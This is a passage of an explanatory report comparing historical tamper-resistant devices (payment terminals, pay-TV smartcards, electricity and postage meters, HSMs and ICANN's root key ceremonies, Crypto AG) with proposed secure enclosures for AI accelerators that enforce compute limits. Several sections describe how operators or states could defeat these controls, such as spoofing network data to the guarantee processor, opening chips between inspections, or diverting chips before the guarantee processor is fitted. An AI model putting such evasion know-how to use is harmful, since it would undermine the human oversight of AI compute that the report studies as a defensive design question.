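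PTS includes rules for manufacturing and transport up to the point where someone loads the payment keys. Grant Thornton reports that version 5 brought these rules into laboratory testing. However, the PCI Security Standards Council noted in 2022 that vendors had to answer the questions but nobody was validating the answers.

An AI chip passes through several companies before it reaches a data centre, so its enclosure would have the same problem. Buyers could compare a random sample of finished chips with the approved design, but they would have to cut the chips open, and the sample might miss altered chips if there were only a few.

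### How far the comparison with AI accelerators goes

Payment terminals show that manufacturers can put switches, meshes and potting into a cheap product and sell it in large numbers, but they are much weaker evidence that such a product can stop a skilled attacker. The low price helped the Cambridge team, who could take a terminal apart for $20. Accelerators are far more expensive, which leaves more money for the enclosure and makes practice attacks costlier.

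The most useful lesson is about where to put the boundary. The flexHEG enclosure would contain the wires between the accelerator and the guarantee processor, but some rules depend on what happens outside it. For example, to enforce a limit on how many accelerators may work together on one training run, the guarantee processor needs reliable information about the network. An attacker who controls a separate networking processor, as Gloor did, might be able to feed the guarantee processor false information without touching the enclosure. The architecture document that Drimer and colleagues recommend would have to cover this network information as well as the secret keys.

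Service openings present a similar risk. The Ingenico's expansion compartment and the Yomani's debug port both gave access that the tamper sensors did not cover. PTS now specifically requires protection against attacks through ventilation openings. AI servers also have debug connections, replaceable parts and cooling openings. Each one should be necessary and have a sensor or wall behind it.

The attackers' aims differ more. A card thief wants the terminal to keep working normally for weeks, so that nobody notices the bug and it records as many cards as possible. Even a modest tamper response is therefore useful, because PTS requires a terminal to stop working as soon as it detects a break-in. Someone who seizes an accelerator doesn't need to hide the damage if the chip still runs.

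Payment companies can also tolerate some successful attacks, because they can look for unusual transactions, cancel stolen cards and refund customers. The PTS rules aim only to make fraud rarer and limit its consequences. But if a banned AI model finishes training on chips that someone has opened, replacing the chips does not undo the training.

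## What happened when the owner of the device was the attacker?

A bank wants its HSM to stay intact, but a television viewer may be willing to break the card that controls which channels they can watch. In *Tamper Resistance* (1996), Anderson and Kuhn wrote that the critical question is always whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to a device. Holders of pay-TV cards and prepayment meters have that access, often to many devices. A data centre operator that dislikes the rules built into its AI chips would also have unsupervised access to them.

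### One secret in every pay-TV card

Satellite broadcasters gave each subscriber a smartcard, a plastic card with a tiny computer in it, to plug into a set-top box. According to Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* (2020), the card held a master key K. It combined K with short messages in the broadcast to calculate a "control word", which the box needed to unscramble the picture:

control word = MAC(K; message 1, message 2, message 3, message 4)

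MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can compute without the key. The control word changed about every half second.

Everyone watching a pay-TV programme needed the same control words, so every card held the same key, K. Anyone who extracted K from one card could forge as many cards as customers would buy, whereas breaking into a bank smartcard exposes only one account. One broadcaster lost its master keys without anyone opening a card, when the buyer of a second-hand PC recovered the broadcaster's deleted subscriber management system from the disk.

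Many people wanted forged cards because broadcasters usually held film rights for only one or two countries and could not sell cards elsewhere, although their signals covered most of Europe. *Tamper Resistance* gives the example of *Star Trek*, which viewers across Europe had watched on British satellite channels until the broadcasts were scrambled in 1993. Germans could then no longer get it legally at any price, and many computer science students started looking for weaknesses in the cards. Ireland and Canada did not yet have laws against selling forged cards.

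Subscribers could also cheat without forging anything. To cancel a subscription, the broadcaster sent an order for that card to stop working, and some subscribers blocked the order and kept watching. The broadcaster could have prevented this by regularly renewing each paying customer's permission to watch, but the system could carry only about ten messages a second, so reaching five million subscribers would have taken nearly six days.

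### How the broadcasters fought back

Pirates typically cloned a new card within months. Replacing all the cards cost several dollars per subscriber, and subscriptions usually brought in less than $20 a month, so broadcasters did not want to do it more than once a year. By mid-1995 the British broadcaster Sky was losing 5% of its revenue to forged cards, mostly sold by mail order from Dublin.

Broadcasters therefore looked for ways to disable the forgeries without replacing the genuine cards. They hid spare keys and algorithms in the cards and switched to them when clones appeared. They also bought clones, looked for small differences from the genuine cards' behaviour, and broadcast code that gave the right answer only on a genuine card. One cable station advertised a free T-shirt but hid the phone number from legitimate viewers, so it got a list of the pirates' customers from the calls.

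Eurocrypt could exclude a single card. Each card had its own key, plus a key for each of the nested groups it belonged to, such as half of all subscribers, then a quarter, then an eighth. To cut off one card, the broadcaster sent a new master key to the half that did not contain it, then to the quarter of the remaining half that did not contain it, and so on. Singling out one card among ten million takes about 24 halvings. With two messages at each step, replacing the master key took 48 messages, or about five seconds. But the broadcaster first had to find out which card's key the pirates were using, and a forged card could contain keys from several cards.

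Later cards had secret algorithms built into their circuits, so pirates had to reconstruct thousands of logic gates. Only a handful of laboratories could do this. The industry hired many of them as consultants and watched the others.

Sky also pursued the sellers of forged cards. Chris Cary, a British pirate, paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse engineer Sky's card and sold forgeries through a front company in Ireland. Sky's security consultants placed a spy in the Dublin sales office, and she copied documents proving that Cary ran the business from Britain. The British authorities did not want to prosecute, so Sky brought a private prosecution and won. Cary absconded from an open prison, but Sky's detectives found him in New Zealand.

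Anderson attributes much of the fall in losses to legal action and to the industry's skill in combining it with technical measures. The legal and technical measures probably reinforced each other, because once cloning required a specialist laboratory and a large sales operation, there were fewer pirates to find and they had more to lose.

### The rising and falling cost of a break

Anderson's estimate of what it takes to break a smartcard has changed with each edition of his textbook. In 2001 he knew of no technology that could keep out a skilled and determined attacker. In 2008 he thought an attack might take a year and more than $1 million, with no certainty of success. In 2020 he expected the cost of cloning a card to fall to tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps to thousands.

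By then, Chinese companies were charging about 30 cents per logic gate to reconstruct a chip's design, or about $30,000 for a typical smartcard with 100,000 gates. Most security chips had features about 100 nanometres wide, and attackers could use on them the tools that test equipment makers were developing for 9-nanometre features.

These figures are one expert's judgements, and they do not apply to enclosures whose sensors stay powered. An accelerator made with the newest manufacturing process would be harder to examine than a smartcard. But its enclosure would stay the same for years while attackers' tools improved, so an attack near the end of the chip's life could cost less than it did when the enclosure was certified.

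### Counting electricity

James Watt licensed his steam engine patents using a sealed counter that recorded each engine's revolutions. His inspectors read the counter and billed the customer (Anderson, 2020, *Monitoring and Metering*). A prepayment electricity meter also measures use in the customer's building, but it can cut off the supply when the credit runs out. Customers add credit by buying a 20-digit code and typing it in. By December 2019, 68 million meters in 98 countries used a specification that Anderson had helped develop for South Africa.

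Each meter has its own key, which the utility creates by encrypting the meter's serial number under a master key. Extracting one meter's key would give a household free electricity, but so would wiring around the meter, which is easier. Utilities look for theft by comparing the electricity supplied to a group of perhaps 30 houses with the codes sold to them. Customers hoard codes, so inspectors can use the comparison only to decide where to look.

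The vending machines in local shops were a better target, because each held the master key for a whole neighbourhood. Thieves stole some of them and sold electricity in competition with the utility. The designers then added a value counter to the machine's security chip. Each sale reduced the counter, and the utility restored it only after the shop had banked the cash. A thief could sell only the credit left on the counter, unless they could also break into the chip.

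Simple mistakes caused much of the damage. One brand of meter went to maximum credit whenever the mains voltage dropped, and young people in Soweto learned to make it drop. The manufacturer had to remove and reprogram 100,000 meters and almost went out of business.

Utilities later replaced the shop machines with online sales points that get their codes from a central service. This left no machine to steal but made the central service a more valuable target. MyBroadband's *Eskom prepaid electricity system breached* (December 2024) reported that criminals had used the South African utility's online vending system to generate codes in bulk. TechCentral reported that the fraud involved hacking internal systems and apparently some Eskom staff, and that Eskom could not estimate its exposure. Eskom put its 2024 losses from all electricity theft, including illegal connections and tampered meters,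 at about 23 billion rand.

Eskom later strengthened its controls and used smart meters to detect fraud sooner. It said it had cut the fraud to "very low levels of activity" by September 2025 (Engineering News, *Eskom reports major gains in containing online vending system breach*). In January 2026 it denied any new breaches (SAnews, *'No new breaches' on Eskom vending system*, 2026).

The criminals in this fraud could get valid codes from the real vending system, so they did not have to open a meter. An authority that issued licences or rule updates to AI chips would have to protect its own systems, including from its own staff, as carefully as it protected the chips.

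### Counting postage

A postage meter lets a company print its own stamps. It keeps two totals, the postage printed so far and the credit remaining, which must add up to all the credit ever bought. Suppose a company has bought $500 of credit and printed $320 of postage, leaving $180. If someone changes the remaining credit to $400, the totals add up to $720 instead of $500, and the meter locks until an inspector opens it.

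Newer meters also print a code calculated with the meter's own key. The post office checks the codes in batches and may deliver a few forged items before it notices. Even a two-digit code is enough to expose systematic fraud, because a forger who guessed the codes would get about 990 of every 1,000 wrong.

The owner cannot avoid these checks, because a stamp is worthless unless the post office accepts the letter. The weak point was the staff who accepted the mail. By 1990 the US Postal Service's losses were above $100 million. A study for the service found that the main problem was companies bribing employees to accept truckloads of unpaid mail, and that meter tampering mattered less.

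### Trucks and ankle tags

Tachographs record the speed and working hours of truck drivers in Europe, and they have been less successful than postage meters. Anderson cites a survey of 1,060 convictions from before the devices went digital. About 70% of the offences exploited weak procedures, such as when two drivers swapped trucks halfway through a journey so their records looked legal. Another 20% involved interfering with the power, cables or seals, and only 6% involved tampering with the instrument itself.

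Digital tachographs encrypt the signal from the sensor on the gearbox. Fraudsters responded by selling a device that simulates a gearbox, so the sensor encrypts and sends false readings. In Britain, a change in the law helped more than the encryption. From March 2018, officers could issue spot fines for past offences they found in a driver's records, and the number of fines rose almost tenfold.

A monitoring device can also get innocent holders accused of tampering. The British government prosecuted several terrorism suspects for tampering with their ankle tags, which tended to break off after about six months. In a later case, a court had Anderson and two colleagues wear the tags. Anderson's broke when it caught on a radiator, and a colleague's broke after a game of football. The plastic suffered from fatigue fractures. An inspector who found a cracked AI chip enclosure in another country's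 data centre would have to distinguish wear from tampering, and a mistake could end an agreement.

### Films in the cinema

A cinema owns the equipment that decrypts its films, so the Hollywood studios need that equipment to resist the cinema's own staff. Their specification, known as DCI, requires the media block, the unit that decrypts the picture and sound, to meet FIPS 140-2 level 3 and to erase its keys after physical tampering, according to Cinepedia's *Media Block*. But NIST's *Certificate #1874* covers two media blocks with level 3 physical security and only level 2 overall. A unit from the manufacturer GDC has the same two levels, according to its 2020 security policy in the sec-certs collection.

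Cinepedia explains that a studio encrypts each film once and sends the same files to every cinema. The studio then encrypts the film's key separately for each media block. If one block is compromised, the studio can stop sending it keys without affecting the other cinemas.

This works only if investigators can tell which device is leaking. In China, pirates used a server numbered A15591 to make perfect copies of new films on the day they opened (von Sychowski, 2019, *Hunting Ghost No. 1*). Von Sychowski's *The 3 Year Hunt for the 'Ghost No1' Piracy Server* reports that the gang had exploited a flaw in the server's architecture that made it untraceable. In April 2019, Chinese police announced 251 arrests in a case involving 25 films and 230 million yuan ($34.2 million) (Zhang, 2019, *Chinese Police Bring Down Curtain on Hit Movie Piracy Worth USD34.2 Million*). Shine's *Film pirates crackdown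 is a success* confirms that the equipment police seized included the server, which they had been seeking for three years.

Some film pirates had help from cinema staff. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *Criminal Copyright Infringement of Alita Movie Leads to 4-Year Prison Sentence* describes a Chinese case in which two men used a cloned server and its password to get films, including some from the cinema where one of the men worked. The men made more than 1.12 million yuan.

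These cases are better evidence about server design and dishonest staff than about how hard it is to cut into a level 3 enclosure. But they show that being able to revoke one device's keys helps little if a clone can pass as a legitimate device.

### Twelve years of the Xbox One

Console makers have often sold their hardware cheaply and made the money back on games and accessories, so they want consoles to run only software they have approved. Some owners want free games or want to run their own programs, and they can experiment on a console at home for years.

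*Tamper Resistance* reports that rival accessory makers needed several years and millions of dollars to defeat the checks in Sony's PlayStation 2, launched in 2000. Hackers later broke Microsoft's Xbox 360 with a hardware attack called the Reset Glitch Hack. TechSpot compares it with the recent attack on the Xbox 360's successor, the Xbox One.

The Xbox One, released in 2013, lasted far longer. Other consoles of its generation were broken earlier, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a successful attack at a conference in 2026, more than 12 years after the launch, Pure Xbox (2026) reported. He used fault injection to take control of the boot ROM, the first program that runs when the console starts. He had to develop new tools to see what was happening inside the chip, according to Schneier on Security's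 *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). The boot ROM is part of the silicon, so Microsoft cannot fix it with a software update.

The attack works only on the original model, not the later One S or One X. It also requires modifying the circuit board, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* suggests that few people could repeat it at home.

The Xbox One is probably the most encouraging case for AI chips. Its protection was built into a mass-produced processor with no sensor mesh around it, and held for longer than many data centres would want to keep an accelerator. But that does not show how hard people tried to break it. Gaasedelen's was the first public break, and someone with more money and a reason for secrecy could have succeeded earlier.

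### Which of these advantages could AI chips have?

Individual keys would be the easiest protection to provide. The manufacturer could give each chip its own signing key, so that an attacker who extracted one key could not impersonate the other chips. But any secret shared by all the chips, such as the encrypted firmware that Petrie and Aarne consider, would recreate the pay-TV problem, because extracting it from one chip would expose it for all of them.

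Cheap replacement is much harder for AI chips. Pay-TV companies put the security in a card costing a few dollars and left the expensive circuits in the set-top box. The control words therefore had to travel between the two, and some viewers recorded them and posted them online for others to use. The flexHEG design avoids an exposed connection by sealing the guarantee processor in with the accelerator, but nobody can replace the processor without opening or discarding the whole unit. Manufacturers could borrow another idea from pay-TV and include spare algorithms and defences that they activate only after an attack.

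Online checks worked for television, electricity and post because the customer regularly needed something from the operator. An accelerator needs only electricity and data to keep running, but the flexHEG proposal to require an approved update every few months would create a similar dependence. Requiring updates is also better than relying on a cancellation order, which the holder could block to keep using the chip. Anderson expects devices that go online at least occasionally to need much less physical protection than satellite TV cards did. However, the chip itself has to enforce the update requirement, so someone who gets through the enclosure and takes over the guarantee processor may be able to remove it.

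Game companies use a stronger version of this check by running an essential part of an online game on their own servers, so the player never has the whole program. A cloud company that rents out accelerators can likewise keep the hardware in its own buildings, but this does not help when a country insists on owning its chips.

Cutting off a customer can also be illegal. In 1993 a software company director in Scunthorpe, England, was convicted of a crime for using an unlock code to deny a customer access to its data during an invoice dispute. A regime that could switch off a data centre would need clear legal authority to do so.

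A value counter could limit how much a stolen accelerator is worth by stopping the chip after a set amount of computation until it received more credit. As with the vending machines, this would work only while the counter remained intact. But training a leading AI model takes a large number of chips, so opening one chip would gain an attacker little unless the attack was cheap to repeat.

Chip makers would also need a reason to make the protection good. Hollywood studios wanted DVD players to reject discs sold for other parts of the world, but customers preferred players that let them turn this off. So every manufacturer wanted to sell the "second most insecure player on the market", Anderson writes in *Copyright and DRM*. Such a player would please customers without making its manufacturer the studios' main target. Chip makers could be tempted to do the same if their customers disliked the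 rules.

Legal penalties could deter companies from opening chips or selling ones that others had opened. The pay-TV industry's trouble with Ireland suggests that companies in this business would move to countries with weaker laws, and that closing the legal gaps could take years. A government that opened its own chips would not have to fear its own courts, but it might fear losing access to the next generation of chips, as a cinema caught copying films could lose access to new films.

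## How much of the protection comes from guards, procedures and inspection?

Few people get to be alone with a working HSM, whereas pay-TV viewers could work on their cards at home for as long as they liked. Most HSMs sit in locked rooms, and the staff who load, repair and destroy them have to follow set procedures. Weingart calls this kind of protection "environmental security", which includes guards, cameras, badge readers and access policies. Entrust relied on it in 2025, when it responded to the break-in to its nShield appliance by pointing out that customers should keep these products in secure places.

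### From the factory to the customer

Protection has to start at the factory. The maker can give each device a private signing key and issue a certificate for the matching public key, so others can later check that the device is genuine. The Luna CA3 required such a certificate before it copied its keys to another card.

The device then has to be shipped to the customer, and armed forces had already learned how easily keys leak on the way to their users. According to *Tamper Resistance*, the Walker family sold US Navy key material to the Russians for over 20 years, and engineers then tried to reduce the "street value" of such material to zero. An HSM maker can do this by shipping the device without the customer's keys. According to *Building the IBM 4758 secure coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 2001), IBM's 4758 had no "personality" until someone configured it in the field. A thief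 who intercepted a new one would not get any bank's PINs, but could still alter it and send it on.

Customers therefore have to check the HSMs they receive. ICANN planned to test its new HSMs for the internet's root key before using them (Davies, 2015, *Replacement of Root KSK Hardware Security Modules*). It also asked for units with different manufacturing dates and batteries from different production runs, so that one defect would not disable them all. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) includes camera footage of a separate ceremony for acceptance testing. These tests can show that an HSM works, but one with a well-hidden bug might still pass.

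### Two halves of a key

Staff loaded the master key into early HSMs by typing it or plugging in a memory chip that contained it. Anyone who handled the chip could take it home and read it. Banks responded with shared control, in which two or three people each hold one component of the key. The HSM compares two components bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give the key 1101. Someone who knows only 1011 learns nothing about the key, because each of the 16 possible second components would produce a different key.

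In practice, managers often defeated shared control by giving all the components to the engineer. *Tamper Resistance* explains that many senior men thought typing was beneath them, and few people read the manual. One dishonest engineer got the managers to enter their components on a laptop that secretly recorded them. Anderson also found banks that kept a cash machine's master keys on paper in a branch's correspondence file, where any member of staff could look them up.

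### The maintenance engineer

Dishonest engineers were able to disable an early HSM's sensors on one visit and take its keys on the next because the battery was inside the case, which gave them a reason to open it. IBM moved the 4758's batteries outside the sealed core. As *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets* (Anderson, 2001) explains, nobody then had a legitimate reason to open the core, so the device could treat any opening as an attack and disable itself permanently.

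ICANN's first HSMs had batteries sealed inside that only the maker could replace. ICANN did not want a device containing the root key to leave the building, so in 2015 it decided to replace all four HSMs after five years, although the batteries were expected to last ten. Replacing four devices was practical, but an owner of thousands of accelerators could not so easily discard every unit that needed a repair.

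The building also needs maintenance, and *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (Schlyter, 2010) assigned staff to escort the workers who do it. Even the system administrators who served as escorts could enter the fourth security tier only with a witness. When the safes at the Virginia site needed maintenance in April 2026, staff followed written scripts in front of cameras, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026). An escort may not understand an engineer's work, but a recording at least lets an expert check it later.

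### Seven people to use one key

The procedures protecting the internet's root key are probably the best-documented example, because ICANN publishes its scripts, logs and camera footage. ICANN's affiliate PTI keeps copies of the key in HSMs at two sites, in Virginia and California. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people to be present before anyone can use the key.

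| Barrier | People required |
|---|---|
| Door of the safe room | A ceremony administrator and an internal witness |
| Safes holding the HSMs and the credentials | One of two controllers for each safe |
| Deposit boxes holding the credentials | Three of seven crypto officers, each with a physical key |

The crypto officers must come from organisations outside ICANN, PTI and Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN for every officer's credentials to 11223344 and publishes it. The PIN therefore adds almost no protection, and security depends on controlling who can physically get the credentials.

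PTI calculates that there is less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding a group willing to conspire, if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The chance that at least three of the seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. The chance that at least one of the two controllers for a given safe is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Multiplying these gives

0.0038 × 0.0975 × 0.0975 ≈ 0.000036

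or about one in 28,000. The conspirators also need an administrator and a witness. If three people hold each of those roles, the chance falls to about one in 1.4 million.

This calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's. A government that could put pressure on several of them at once would have much better odds, though it would still need three of the outside officers. The calculation also leaves out burglars, who could cut into the safes without an insider's help.

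IANA (2026) reports that the root key operation passed its sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions in the period ending November 2025. This is good evidence that staff follow the procedures, but it does not show that the procedures would stop a determined attacker.

### Bags, seals and gaps in custody

Between ceremonies, each HSM stays in a numbered tamper-evident bag inside a safe. At the next ceremony, someone has to check that it is the same bag and that nobody has opened it. Packet Clearing House also signs domain names. Under its *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2014), the administrator reads out the number on the bag, and an external witness compares it with the number in the script from the previous ceremony.

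Andres Pavez, who manages the root key for ICANN, estimated that staff spend about 80% of a ceremony demonstrating the chain of custody. For the August 2026 ceremony, which had a four-hour slot, that would be more than three hours.

Tamper evidence is worthless if nobody inspects the device. Weingart notes that if inspections are far enough apart, an attacker may not bother to hide the damage, because the stolen information will have served its purpose before anyone looks. The operator of an AI data centre could similarly open its chips just after an inspection and finish a banned training run before the next one.

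ICANN can be strict about gaps in custody because replacing a key that is not yet in service costs little. Its staff carry copies of a new key between the two sites, and the key cannot enter service until every copy has arrived. If they lose track of a copy on the way, the policy requires them to treat the key as compromised and never use it. An AI chip is valuable as soon as it leaves the factory, so scrapping one because of a missing signature would cost much more.

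Staff also supervise the disposal of HSMs. They destroyed two at the Virginia site in April 2026 and two at the California site in August, and IANA published certificates of destruction.

### Why ICANN moved the root key to a level 3 HSM

ICANN originally chose Keyper HSMs partly because they were the only suitable ones with FIPS 140-2 level 4 certification, which its contract to run the root key required. In April 2023, IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* announced that the maker was leaving the business and would offer no successor. The Keyper could not export its keys to another company's device, so ICANN had to generate a new root key as well as choose a new HSM.

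ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains the choice. ICANN preferred a level 4 device but would consider level 3 if other controls could make up the difference. It tested two products in detail, the Thales Luna USB HSM 7 and Utimaco's CSe, and found both suitable. Utimaco is now seeking level 4 validation for the line that includes the CSe. ICANN chose the Luna because its built-in screen lets people at a ceremony see what the device is doing, and because it backs up keys to a dedicated HSM. The Luna was then under review for FIPS 140-3 level 3.

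Mitchell (2024) announced the decision on a public mailing list, where a subscriber, Michael StJohns, asked what would happen if someone attacked an unplugged Luna. Pavez confirmed that the module cannot erase its stored keys without power. Its only battery runs the clock. Hard epoxy covers the circuits, and Pavez said that removing it would leave the module inoperable. StJohns replied that an attacker with enough money might still extract a key from an inoperable module. Anderson scraped the potting off another level 3 device with a knife, which supports this objection but isn't evidence about the quality of Thales's epoxy.

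ICANN said it accepted the weaker protection because the batteries that power a level 4 tamper response were a possible single point of failure, and because it wanted a device that could sit in a safe for long periods without losing its key. It also said that if intruders ever reached the HSMs, it would respond the same way at either level. Presumably it would replace the root key, since it could not be sure the old one was safe.

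This second argument is incomplete, because the difference between the levels matters most before the key has been replaced. If the HSM has erased its key, the thieves have nothing to use, but otherwise they may be able to forge signatures until computers around the world stop trusting the old key. ICANN is in effect relying on its safes and alarms to make such a theft very unlikely.

The new key took over on 11 October 2026, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), and ICANN plans to revoke the old one in January 2027. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) notes that ICANN had changed its rules to allow FIPS 140-3 level 3 or higher. Wessels's *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (2025) reports that Verisign has also replaced its Keypers with a Thales product for the separate key that signs the root zone's contents.

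### A device that needs no trusted officer on site

The root key's HSMs depend on trustworthy people being present whenever anyone uses them. The 4758's designers wanted their device to stay secure even when nobody on site could be trusted. Smith and colleagues describe it as secure for its whole lifetime, not just between resets by the customer's security officers.

The safety of a reset depends on the person who checks the device before the keys are reloaded. With an early HSM that had a lid switch, if an engineer changing the battery had also replaced the software, the custodians would have reloaded their keys into a machine that the engineer controlled.

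The 4758 checked its own software through secure boot. The most trusted layer ran first and validated the next layer before handing over control, and so on up to the customer's application. Before each handover, the hardware blocked access to secrets that the next layer was not authorized to read, so a malicious application could not read the secrets of earlier layers.

Attestation lets someone far away benefit from these checks. Suppose a bank in London wants to know what is running on a device in another country. It sends the device a random number. A trusted layer of software on the device signs a statement containing that number and the application's identity, using a key the application cannot read. The bank checks the signature against the maker's certificate. Because the bank sends a new number each time, the device's holder cannot replay a statement signed before the software changed.

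Attestation also depends on the enclosure. The bank can trust the signature because a break-in should have erased the signing key. If an attacker gets past the sensors and copies the key, a fake device can sign any statement, and the bank cannot tell that it is fake. A valid signature also does not show that the software is safe. A 4758 could correctly report that it was running IBM's banking program, even though that program had flaws that leaked PINs.

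The Luna has a more limited check for storage and transport. It calculates a fingerprint of its firmware, settings and secrets before staff put it away, and they can compare this with a new fingerprint when they take it out. The comparison should reveal a change to the device, but not that an attacker has read the key without changing anything.

A remote AI chip needs protection more like the 4758's than the root key's. The people with daily access to the chip may be the ones its rules are meant to constrain, so a distant regulator would have to rely on the chip's own signed statements or send inspectors.

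### Can an enclosure work without the building?

This record could mean that HSM enclosures work only inside guarded buildings. ICANN gave up the ability to erase keys without power but kept the safes and witnesses. According to *Tamper Resistance*, many banks buy expensive HSMs mainly for formal compliance and rely on other access controls to protect the HSMs from attack. If so, the lack of a published physical break at level 4 may be partly because skilled attackers rarely get enough time with a working device.

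Alternatively, layers may allow each part to be imperfect. Weingart compares this to a bank vault, where a thief who gets through the steel walls still has to break the lock on each deposit box. Needing two kinds of tools makes the job harder, though perhaps not twice as hard.

Layered protection better explains the root key's security. ICANN wanted a level 4 device but decided that a weaker one was good enough behind its other barriers. A strong enclosure might still work without such barriers, since the 4758 and payment terminals were designed for places where the people nearby might be hostile. Evidence that it would work there has to come from attacks on the device itself.

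Layers of security help only if the attacker has to get past each one, and a data centre's operator already controls the doors, cameras and guards. Anderson raised a similar problem in 2001 about a British bill that would let officials demand keys from a company's staff and forbid the staff from telling their employer. Keeping the server in a guarded vault would not protect the keys, because the guards could be forced to cooperate. Anderson argued for devices that enforce a rule, such as destroying a key on a set date, whatever their users do. He noted that organisations mostly use tamper-resistant hardware where they distrust one another, and gave the verification of nuclear treaties as an example.

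Outside witnesses can restore some of the missing layers, as ICANN's crypto officers do, and foreign inspectors could play a similar role in an AI agreement. But witnesses can watch every use of the root key because its HSMs spend most of the year switched off in sealed bags. AI accelerators run day and night, so an inspector who visits every few months would see only a small part of what they do.

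## How do state attackers differ from the attackers that certification assumes?

A government that controls an AI data centre's guards can also destroy thousands of chips while it learns to open them. FIPS 140 level 4 protection should withstand a well-funded organisation, but that description fits a university laboratory as well as a superpower.

### IBM's three classes

When IBM launched the 4753 in 1991, its engineers sorted attackers into three classes. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* matches each class to the products that were supposed to stop it.

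| Class | What the attackers have | Product built to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clever outsiders | Intelligence and moderately sophisticated equipment, but often too little knowledge of the system | A typical microcontroller |
| 2. Knowledgeable insiders | Specialist training, potential access to most of the system and often very good tools | The early 4753 |
| 3. Funded organisations | Teams with complementary skills, a great deal of money and the most advanced analysis tools | The 4758 |

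Clever outsiders usually look for an existing weakness. Funded organisations can analyse a system in depth and design a new attack, and they may also recruit knowledgeable insiders.

Skill, money and equipment no longer go together as reliably as the attacker classes assume. Anderson notes that clever outsiders rent time on equipment that only funded organisations once had. Weingart anticipated this in 2000, when the tools and skills for working on microscopic circuits were spreading to universities. He mentions attackers who used an ion beam to reconnect fuse links inside smartcards, which returned the cards to a debugging state in which they would output the contents of their key registers.

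Anderson now also puts commercial competitors and university security teams, including his own, in the third class. The class therefore ranges from his team, which failed to break the 4758's hardware, up to states.

A rating also becomes less reliable as attackers' tools improve. Weingart warned that any evaluation of physical security has to be repeated periodically, and gave as an example the plan to review FIPS 140 every five years. NIST replaced the 2001 version after 18 years.

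### What a state can add

A state that buys accelerators for its own data centres already owns the samples it needs for practice. Its engineers can X-ray some chips to find the sensors, cut into others to see what triggers the alarm, and start again with a new chip after each mistake. They can also take years over it. (The attack-potential scores used for HSMs and payment terminals stop rising after about a month and ten samples.)

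Petrie and Aarne expect a state to assign hundreds of specialists to a secret operation and perhaps thousands to an open one. These specialists could use the state's own chip-analysis laboratories and methods that outsiders have never seen. Weingart wrote that the US government had by then studied physical security for more than 25 years and that the results were still classified.

A state may also have the design files. It can order a company under its jurisdiction to hand them over, or it can steal them from a company abroad. The manufacturer's documents would have saved the team that attacked the Luna CA3 weeks of work on its firmware.

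A state with agents in the supply chain may not need to break in. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who divert some accelerators before the manufacturer adds the guarantee processor, so those chips would have no rules to remove. Building the guarantee processor into the main chip would make this harder, because the factory would then make both at once.

Finally, a state has legal control of the site. A thief who steals an HSM has to finish the attack before the police arrive, but a state can close the building, keep inspectors out and order the staff to help.

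Nobody has shown that an enclosure can withstand all this. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. The paper drew on a workshop with hardware security researchers.

### Crypto AG, a maker owned by spies

An intelligence agency that controls the manufacturer can weaken a device before anyone seals it. One example is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made encryption machines from the 1950s and sold them abroad. The main official account of the case is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services. GPDel had access to Swiss intelligence files and to a secret American history of the operation.

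US intelligence first used the company with its Swedish owner's agreement. In 1970 the US and German services became its joint owners, and the Germans withdrew at the end of 1993. The company exported what GPDel calls "weak" devices, whose encryption an intelligence service could break with realistic effort. More than 100 countries bought its machines, according to Swissinfo.

Outsiders had great difficulty finding this out. Swiss foreign intelligence knew from 1993 that foreign services owned the company, and it collected technical details so it could also read the weak devices' messages. But it did not tell the federal police, who investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 and gave up without establishing who owned it.

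The Swiss government also bought from Crypto AG, and GPDel found that the company never sold it weak devices. The government had experts who could check the machines and even influence their design. Another Swiss company did sell the government insecure devices, including some to the intelligence services. GPDel concluded that a buyer needs its own expertise in cryptography, and that this expertise is inseparable from knowing how to break other countries' encryption. It also concluded that Switzerland could rely only on suppliers that develop and make their devices there.

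The weakness in Crypto AG's machines was in the encryption, so a better sensor mesh would not have helped its customers. The Swiss solution, buying from domestic suppliers, would not work for an AI treaty. If a country made the enclosures for its own chips, its rivals would suspect a hidden way in. If a rival made them, the country would suspect a hidden way to spy on its chips or switch them off.

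Petrie and Aarne are concerned that a state that helped to design the enclosure might leave it vulnerable to one particular kind of laser attack. They are also concerned that a state could sabotage others by making their accelerators fail on a signal, or by introducing small errors that slow down their research. One partial remedy is to put three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each unit, give them the same instructions and follow the majority, so that two uncompromised processors would outvote a compromised one. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that adding processors may give a single compromised one more opportunity to sabotage the chip. Voting also would not fix a weakness in the enclosure.

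### The encryption devices that landed in China

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3E surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing at a military airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. The two governments disagreed about whether China had the right to inspect the aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). Because the aircraft was on a Chinese base, China could inspect it without resolving that disagreement.

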